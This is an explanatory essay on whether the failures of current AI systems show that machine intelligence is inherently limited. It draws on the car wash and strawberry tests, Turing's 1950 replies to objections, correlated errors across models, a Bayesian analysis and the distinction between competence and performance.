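# Do the failures of current AI systems show that machine intelligence is inherently limited?

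## The argument from failure and what it claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes, some of which look absurd to any adult. Many writers treat these mistakes as signs of a permanent limit. They argue that because today's machines fail at some task, no machine will ever do it, or no machine will ever match human intelligence. This is the argument from failure. As early as 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing explained it as a generalisation from the few simple machines that people had seen.

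A moderate version of the argument comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, which in April 2023 described AI technologies as "inherently limited in their capacity to replicate human intelligence". Its evidence was that language models made unpredictable errors despite vast training data, self-driving cars had not reached the roads at scale after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and medical AI had brought meagre gains. Chatham House attributed these failures to missing capacities, such as handling ambiguity, adapting to new information and telling truth from untruth, and suggested that AI's "growing pains" might turn out to be inherent limitations. It also conceded that AI will someday succeed in areas where it now struggles. The failures were reasonable grounds for warning governments about what to rely on in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence that AI's limitations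 are inherent.

Peter Denning, an American computer scientist, goes further in the book *Turing's Mistake*, which Sandle reviewed in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (2026). According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning's argument centers on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot put into words. The main example is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database. After 40 years it held 25 million entries but still could not give expert systems the ability of human experts. Denning extends this to language models, which in this account only manipulate words, and then to computers in general, on the grounds that computation needs encoded data and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. Cyc only weakly supports so broad a conclusion, because its failure is evidence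 about writing facts down by hand, which is not how language models learn.

### How language models work

Most of the failures in this debate come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets its strength. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, chunks that are often parts of words.

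Training begins with prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A trained model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Developers repeat the prediction and adjustment on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months.

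After a model has learned to predict the next word, human workers compare several of its answers and pick the best, and developers use those choices to adjust the model further. For mathematics and computer code, developers can also reward the model automatically whenever its answer passes a check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, attributes much of the recent progress to this later training and to extra computing power at the time of use. So an argument that describes a current model as a mere next-word predictor leaves out this later training.

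To generate text, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A model with one checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and correctly answered "coffee".

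An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark score can mislead if the model's training data included the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination.

### Four steps and three scopes

Set out in full, the argument from failure has four steps:

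1. Current AI systems fail at some task X.
2. They fail because they lack an ability that X requires.
3. The lack belongs to their whole design, so every system of that design shares it.
4. What this design lacks, every machine lacks.

If all four hold, no machine will ever do X. To conclude that no machine will match human intelligence, one must also assume that human intelligence requires X. That is easier to accept if X is common sense than if it is, say, counting the letters in a word.

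A failed test is direct evidence only that a system failed. The system may have the ability but not use it under the test conditions. If it lacks the ability, another model of the same design may have it. If no model of that design can have it, a different kind of system may. Each step from a failure to a broader limit therefore needs its own evidence, and people can accept one step without accepting the next. Mitchell, for instance, attributes the unevenness of current AI to "intrinsic limitations" of language models, but points out in the same passage that language models are far from the only kind of AI system.

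A limit may apply to one model, to one design, or to all machines, including those nobody has thought of yet. If it applies to one model, a related model or a successor may not have it. If it applies to a design, such as language models, more data and larger networks of the same kind will not help. A limit is inherent to a kind of system if no further engineering, data or computing power could overcome it in that kind of system, so a limit can be inherent to language models without applying to other machines. "Design" is also a loose term. A network that must answer at once, the same network with a chain of thought, and an agent that can run code are all commonly called language models, but they may have quite different limits.

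### A question about a car wash

A small failure from 2026 shows how a claim about what AI cannot do can broaden as people repeat it. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kevin, who had tried it on four chatbots. All four recommended walking. IBM later described the reactions on social media, where some users blamed the question for being unclear and others took the result as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent. One wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." The claim had broadened from four chatbots to LLMs and then to AI in general, without any new evidence.

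Better evidence soon came from *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which Wunderlich put the question to each model once, and 42 of the 53 chose walking. Over ten further runs per model, 33 never chose driving, the right answer, while five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Google's Gemini. All five are language models, so whatever kept the other models from the right answer is not shared by every language model.

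Wunderlich gives conflicting accounts of whether the failing models lacked an ability, writing first that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 and later that models do not fail because they lack the capability. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its instructions consisted only of a reasoning template. With the same template inside a larger commercial prompt, it did so in 6 of 20 trials or in none, depending on the version.

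*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions of this type, in which numbers distract from an unmet precondition. One example involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the misleading framing and asked again, the models often supplied the missing common sense, and the researchers conclude that the fault lies in "elicitation, not competence". That conclusion is probably too strong, because they ran this follow-up on cases where the model had identified the problem and carried on regardless. The result is weak evidence about the many cases where the model never identified the problem. The 54.8% should also be treated with caution, because the researchers selected questions that had already made a model fail.

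A right answer can mislead just as easily. A model might recommend driving because it has registered that the car must come along, or because driving is its default in walk-or-drive questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two with 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. Replacing a heavy couch with a lamp, for example, reverses the sensible choice. Their measure, selectivity, is

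S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is the probability that the model picks the cautious option when the condition applies and p_R the probability that it picks the same option when the condition is gone. A model that always plays safe gets p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. Claude Opus 4.6, perfect in Wunderlich's test, was also perfect when the condition applied, but it kept to the cautious option in 18% of trials when the condition was gone, which gives S of about 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87. Nine of the ten models fell below them and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out slightly above, at 0.88. The human figure flatters people somewhat, since the same ratings decided which scenarios stayed in the test.

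Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models. The models' preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, only shifted towards driving. Distance would have made no difference if the need to bring the car had decided their answers. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question at 100 metres. The same model had chosen driving in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, so a single question is not enough to establish what even one model can do.

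The design-wide claim could still hold in a weaker form. Language models may share a tendency to let a prominent cue outweigh an unstated condition, even though some of them get the car wash question right. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many failures and class some as "fundamental", meaning intrinsic to the architecture of language models. One is weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the context calls for another. They attribute it partly to how the network spreads its attention over a text and partly to training on next-token prediction. The design-wide claim needs a hypothesis of this kind about the mechanism, which a list of errors cannot provide. They also list possible remedies, including changes to the architecture, so they are not describing a limit of all machines.

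### Not yet, not by this method, not ever

Claims that AI "cannot" do something can require different kinds of evidence. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that general-purpose AI cannot do useful household work with robots, they meant that it could not do so yet. Tests of current systems are the right evidence for that claim, and a later system that could do the work would refute it.

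In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Their "never" applies only to that method, so a machine that learned from video or from a body of its own could match people without proving them wrong. Anyone defending such a claim must explain what the method leaves out and why more of the same training will not supply it.

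Denning's claim covers all machines, including those nobody has built, so no number of failures by existing systems can establish it. A single machine that matched human intelligence would refute it. The claim therefore needs an argument from principle. Denning locates the obstacle in the body and in what people cannot put into words, while the sociologist Harry Collins locates it in the upbringing people receive within a society.

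Writers move easily between these claims. In the subtitle of *The limits of knowledge in AI*, Herrmann-Pillath (2026) claims that AI can "never" achieve human intelligence, but the opening paragraph restricts this to current approaches, above all language models, and allows that radically different ones could succeed. One piece of evidence is a chatbot that knew of Herrmann-Pillath's research collaboration with a colleague but not that the two are married. The marriage is not in the public record, so a human stranger with the same records would have made the same mistake.

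### Ability and experience

Denning remarks that a robot violinist, lacking a biological body, could not grasp how a musician feels while playing. This combines a question about ability with one about consciousness. Listeners can judge whether a robot plays as well as a virtuoso, but they cannot tell from its playing whether it feels anything. The argument from failure is based on what machines do, so it concerns ability, and feeling is relevant only if its absence affects performance. Mitchell suggests something like this when she lists caring about consequences among the things that training on text leaves out.

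Even with consciousness set aside, people disagree about what matching human intelligence would take. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in the journal *Nature* that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" already. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their call for fair comparisons free of anthropocentric bias, the habit of concluding that a machine lacks an ability because it does a task differently from a human. They and Denning are assessing the same generation of machines, but they disagree partly about the standard to apply, and more test results will not settle that part of the disagreement.

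### Shortcomings at the end of 2026

AI systems have "jagged" abilities, meaning that they excel at some very hard tasks but still fail at some easy ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed what most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. But by September, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Mukunda notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

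Other failures on the list persist. Language models produce fluent but false statements, including citations of works that do not exist. They do so less often than they used to, but still too often to be used in medicine or finance without human checks.

AI agents can still fail on long projects because they lose track of their progress or don't recover from a small error. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which a pop-up advertisement derailed an entire task. They reported that agents succeeded at 50% of software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and 80% of those that take about 25 minutes. They also report that the length of task agents can manage doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, agents would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take most of a working day by December 2026, so this shortcoming is a matter of degree and is shrinking fast.

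AI systems are further behind at physical work. Robots that run on models combining vision, language and movement can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room. They still fail when faced with odd-shaped objects or unexpected events, and they still cannot do general housework.

A new employee improves on the job over months of practice and correction, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it learns in one conversation is gone in the next unless developers store it as notes or train the model again. Bengio and colleagues describe long-term memory and continuous learning from users as a key area of development. Developers choose to keep the weights fixed during deployment. Neural networks can change their weights at any time, as they do throughout training.

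## Can the machines seen so far tell us about all machines?

The last step of the argument from failure goes from the machines people have built to every machine that anyone could build. Some writers support this step with an argument from principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, holds that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that its builders would need to model. Without such an argument, the step is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Inductions can be sound. It is safe to believe that all copper conducts electricity, even though nobody has tested all of it, because every piece shares the structure that makes copper conduct. It is much less clear that every future machine will share whatever makes existing machines fail.

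### Turing's list of disabilities

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One was based on the limits that mathematicians such as Kurt Gödel had proved for formal systems. Another was a group of claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new and making mistakes.

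Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought that most of them came from induction, much of it unconscious. A person has seen thousands of machines. They are ugly, each has one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and none of them varies its behaviour much. The person concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing had seen people make the same mistake about computers. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of computers, people often refused to believe what they could do unless they were also told how they worked.

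Turing blamed many of the defects on small storage. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, or roughly 20 kilobytes. A machine with few states cannot respond differently to many situations, so Turing treated the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour as a complaint about storage. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with a capacity of a billion bits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine, would fool an average questioner in at least three out of ten five-minute conversations.

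If a machine fails because it has too little storage, its failure doesn't show that machines with more storage would fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise gives limited storage and speed as reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the machines seen so far to all machines. This reply is somewhat weaker now that an ordinary phone holds far more than a billion binary digits. Anyone who uses it today should name the resource that machines still lack and say what would happen if they had it, because otherwise any failure could be explained away by saying that machines are still too small.

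Turing did not think that more storage guaranteed success. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a 1951 letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in which Turing calls the difference between brains and machines "largely a quantitative matter". He adds that imitating a brain might take more storage than people will ever have, or that they might have enough and never find a suitable programme. So people might never get a machine to do a given task, even though a machine could do it. Turing's 1950 paper had already separated what machines could do from what existing machines did by asking whether "imaginable computers" would do well, which no test of the computers of the day could answer.

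Turing compared generalising from the machines seen so far to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children may have met hundreds of people, but all in one place. They would discover their mistake if they spent a day in Calais, but not by meeting a hundred more neighbours, which would only make them more confident.

### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

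The claim that machines never do anything really new is about a century older than Turing's paper. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later writers turned this into a general rule that machines only do what people tell them to do.

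The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in a 1949 book on calculating machines but did not treat it as a general rule. Turing reports that Hartree thought it might still be possible to build electronic equipment that could learn or "think for itself", although the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed, and added that the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to believe the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but did not show that it couldn't. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right programme, it could mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could too.

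Lovelace's own notes fit this reading. She made the remark to guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She was judging the engine from its plans, and she wrote that no one could fully settle how far it could follow mathematical analysis until it was working.

Hartree was less open-minded in public than Turing's quotation of him suggests. He had campaigned against the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, and Gonçalves quotes his letter to *The Times* insisting that the machines could do only precisely what their operators instructed. In a separate article, *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes Hartree as using Lovelace's notes to play down Turing's claims for machines. Turing's reading fairly describes the passage in Hartree's 1949 book, but perhaps not why Hartree brought Lovelace into the dispute.

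Turing also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not fully worked out the consequences of his own instructions. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues objected in 2001 that this kind of surprise is superficial, since a programmer's carelessness or a hardware fault can produce it without the computer originating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people originate something in the relevant sense whenever they produce a new sentence that suits the conversation, and it leaves open whether a computer could do the same. Language models now routinely produce such sentences. A critic who still denies that they originate anything needs a stricter standard, and should check whether ordinary human conversation meets it.

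### Why existing machines are a poor sample

A small sample can support a conclusion about a very large group. Pollsters learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand of them, but only because they choose the thousand more or less at random. Existing machines are not a random sample of all possible designs. Engineers built what they could with the money, parts and ideas available at the time, and then copied what worked. Digital computers have existed for less than a century and large language models for only a few years.

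The range of possible machines is also wider than the word "machine" suggests. What a universal computer does depends on its programme, so "no computer can do X" is a claim about every programme that anyone could ever write. Basing that claim on the failures of current systems is like using the books in one library to conclude what no book will ever contain.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared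 a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A new generation of better models may therefore add less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

Random picking is a generous baseline, since some wrong answers tempt almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the baseline. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, partly dealt with this by allowing for the difficulty of each item. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was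 worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between the errors of two models. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more models with errors this closely related would never bring the panel up to three. One reservation is that "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were divided. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

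*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes even very different forecasters' errors in the same direction. But the paper's suggested causes are plausible: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer, the type of neural network all three models use.

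Asking the same model again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model that repeated its own answers most, even an unlimited number of ratings would have been worth only 1.13 independent ones.

People also choose which failures to talk about. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), which applies Turing's list of objections to today's critics of language models, notes a tendency to look selectively at cases where machines fail. The car wash question, for example, became famous because chatbots failed to give the right answer, "drive".

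### How much should a failure change the odds?

A poor sample can still provide some information, depending on how surprising the failure would be if success were possible. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, an essay on the website LessWrong, gives two examples. If buses normally come every ten minutes and none has come for half an hour, that is strong evidence that no buses are running. If a suspect does not confess, that is only weak evidence of innocence, since guilty suspects often keep quiet too.

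Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. Let p be the probability, before any test, that no machine can do X. Let q be the probability that the machines tried so far would all fail even if X is possible. If X is impossible, they are certain to fail. So after they fail, the probability that no machine can do X is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

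To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that p, the probability that X is impossible, is 0.2, and that today's machines are so limited that q, the probability that they would fail even if X is possible, is 0.9. Their failure raises the probability that X is impossible only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.22, because failure was likely either way.

Now suppose that engineers have worked on X so long and seriously that, if X were possible, they would have succeeded by now with probability 0.7. Then q is 0.3, and their failure raises the probability that X is impossible from 0.2 to about 0.45. That change is large enough that anyone who starts with these numbers should take the failure seriously.

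If ten models fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how independent their failures are. If the failures are independent and each had a 0.9 chance of happening, the chance that all ten models would fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which gives a probability of impossibility of about 0.42. Ten quick tests would then count for almost as much as the long effort. But if the models are nearly identical, then once one has failed the others almost certainly will too, and ten failures count as little more than one. Treating them as somewhere between one and two independent failures leaves the probability of impossibility between 0.22 and 0.24.

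There is also a limit to how much the failures of a single design can show about all machines. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that no machine can do X, 0.4 that language models can, and 0.4 that only some other design can. If language models then fail so thoroughly that everyone rules them out, the two remaining possibilities keep their ratio of one to two, so the probability that no machine can do X rises to one third. More failures by language models cannot raise it further, because they are equally likely under both remaining possibilities. The same limit applies to a 2025 claim by Nguyen and Welch, quoted in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, that the limitations of generative AI tools come from the transformer architecture and that no technical improvement or scaling can remove them. Even if that claim is right, it rules out only one design.

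One success brings the probability to zero, however many failures came before it, provided that the success is not due to contamination.

By the same formula, raising the probability that X is impossible from 0.2 to 0.95 requires a q of about 0.013. Someone that confident has to assume that if X were possible, machines would almost certainly have done it already. That assumption is hard to believe about matching human intelligence as a whole, when the machines are this new and still improving quickly.

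### When failure is strong evidence

Repeated failure can be evidence that something is impossible. For centuries inventors tried to build perpetual-motion machines with wheels, weights, water and magnets. Their failure was good evidence that nobody could build one, even before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics to explain why. Someone who thinks the failures of current AI systems show an inherent limit can fairly ask why AI should be different.

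Failures are stronger evidence of a limit on all machines when they occur in very different systems, because such systems have fewer causes of failure in common. The decades of work on Cyc, for example, tested a single method. It would be much stronger evidence if hand-written rules, networks trained on text and robots that learn from their own movements all failed at the same task.

Failure is also good evidence of a limit only if people have tried hard enough that success was otherwise likely. Turing thought that someone might be able to make a machine that enjoys strawberries and cream, but that any attempt would be idiotic. The absence of such a machine is therefore almost no evidence that it is impossible. An inherent limit would be more believable if results stopped improving while computing power, data and new ideas kept growing. When each generation gets further than the last, as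 AI agents do on long software tasks, the current generation's failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

Critics should also say in advance what would count as doing X. Turing noticed that when someone describes how a machine could do one of the things on the list, people tend to dismiss the method as "rather base." If critics reject any success achieved by a mechanical method, their claim no longer rests on what machines have failed to do.

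Even long and serious effort can mislead, as a recent case from computer science shows. The case concerns a problem with a set of switches and a list of rules, where each rule names three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. 许 (2026) explains in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that researchers had found shortcuts, but the work still grew exponentially with all of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method would ever avoid this exponential growth, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

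In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the new method's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n switches, which is eventually slower growth than any exponential with a fixed rate. Computer scientists had a precisely stated problem and had not found such a method in 27 years. Their failure was a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, even though it turned out to be false.

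Optimists also argue by induction. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing wrote that "a great positive reason" for believing in thinking machines was that machinery could imitate any small part of a man. But success with the parts does not guarantee success with the whole, and rising benchmark scores do not guarantee that machines will reach human intelligence. Turing admitted in 1950 that the only really satisfactory support for his own prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

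## When a failed test shows a missing ability

The second step of the argument from failure is that AI systems fail at a task because they lack an ability the task requires. That is often the right explanation, but sometimes a system has the ability and an obstacle hides it. Psychologists have developed ways to distinguish these two cases in infants and animals, who cannot explain why they failed a test, and researchers now apply these methods to machines.

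### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Native speakers also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

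Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. They might just have poor control of their hands, so psychologists designed a test that only required looking. They had babies watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if they had expected them to fall.

The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught it American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. The vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, so the result made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

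Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that machines know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Researchers who study language models often warn that a system may score well without having an ability, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that these researchers rarely warn that a system may have an ability and still score badly.

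They see this one-sidedness as a sign of anthropocentric bias, of which they describe two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing, even though something else about the test may have caused it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model which does as well as people, but in a different way, has no general ability. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method, whereas a model that has memorised a giant table of sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

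People may also excuse human errors as slips while treating every machine error as ignorance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of requiring near-perfect grammar from a neural network before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring people's mistakes.

The "ideal conditions" need limits, however. If they include a helper who supplies the answers, every system would count as competent at every task. Help should remove an obstacle without doing the part of the task the test is supposed to measure.

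### The robustness argument

Critics often argue that a language model lacks an ability despite doing well on some tests of it, because its success is fragile. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this robustness argument with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student understands arithmetic, but then learns that the student does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions the tutor kept reusing.

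For a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains the model's successes.

This conclusion is weaker than the second step of the argument from failure, because it lowers confidence that the model has the ability without establishing that the ability is missing. Confidence should fall further when another explanation fits the results well. In the car wash experiments, models' answers shifted with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, which suggests that the models were relying on distance. That pattern is better evidence of a missing ability than a wrong answer alone.

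Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be informative but raise several difficulties, one of which is that something other than a missing ability may explain the failure. If the other instructors had written their questions in Roman numerals, the student's poor marks would show little about arithmetic. In terms of the first premise, knowing arithmetic would not have been enough for the task.

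Deciding what counts as a new task is also difficult. Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs by telling them a story in which someone misses a crucial event. If a model has read thousands of such stories, a version with different names is hardly new, and success on it shows little. A very different story is a better test of understanding, but it may also be harder for other reasons. Critics, and anyone who cites a model's success as evidence of an ability, therefore need the same standard for how new a task must be. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that familiarity matters a great deal to human test scores too.

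It is also unclear how finely to define an ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs, however well it uses information. On a very loose definition, even a chess computer has beliefs. Similarly, a model that fails to multiply two ten-digit numbers without writing anything down clearly lacks that narrow ability, but so do most people, and few would conclude that those people don't understand multiplication.

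These difficulties do not refute the robustness argument, but they leave critics with more explanations to rule out. Anyone who defends the model also needs to test their explanation for a failure, because someone can always think of an excuse. The usual test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure disappears.

### The letters in "strawberry"

For a long time, language models could not reliably say how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model receives the word as tokens, never as a sequence of letters. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method of tokenisation, chooses the tokens by how often strings of letters occur in a large body of text. Each token becomes a number, and the model works with those numbers.

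A language model might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem of perception. If they are right, the failure provides little evidence about the model's ability to reason.

But the tokens don't make counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves the simple point that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. For "strawberry" this gives

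r("strawberry") = r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

There are finitely many tokens, so a model could in principle learn how many r's each one contains and add them up.

Tokenisation, the popular explanation for the strawberry failure, may not be the main cause of such errors. In *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks about letters, models' accuracy at counting depended more on how many times the letter appeared in the word than on how the word was split into tokens. This suggests that models have trouble keeping count as well as identifying letters.

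*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, but small changes to it could still cause errors. Google's Gemini answered wrongly when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The paper's few hand-picked examples don't show how common such errors were, but they do show that a correct answer to one famous question is weak evidence of a general ability to count. An agent with a code interpreter can avoid the problem by writing a line of code that counts the letters.

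### Obstacles in the test

A test nearly always requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding the question or giving the answer in a certain form. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much this matters. They tested 13 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on grammar, word prediction, analogies and trick questions. For each ability, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

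The grammar test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, researchers asked the model which sentence was more correct. In the less demanding version, they only compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. A model may give the correct sentence a higher probability but still answer the question wrongly, much as a child can speak grammatically without being able to discuss grammar.

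Models generally did better on less demanding tests, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training and found that its abilities in analogy and word prediction showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

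In the less demanding version of the analogy test, models chose from a list of answers, so a model that couldn't solve the analogies could still score some points by guessing. That alone could make the difference between the two versions larger for weak models. The grammar result avoids this problem, because guessing gets half the questions right in both versions, but it was only just significant (p = 0.046). The word prediction result is firmer because it compares the probabilities that models gave to the right word, which involves no guessing.

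Unequal preparation can also make a comparison unfair. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence, and people did better. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Even if the examples taught the models the task, the people had practised too, so a fair comparison has to allow practice for both or for neither.

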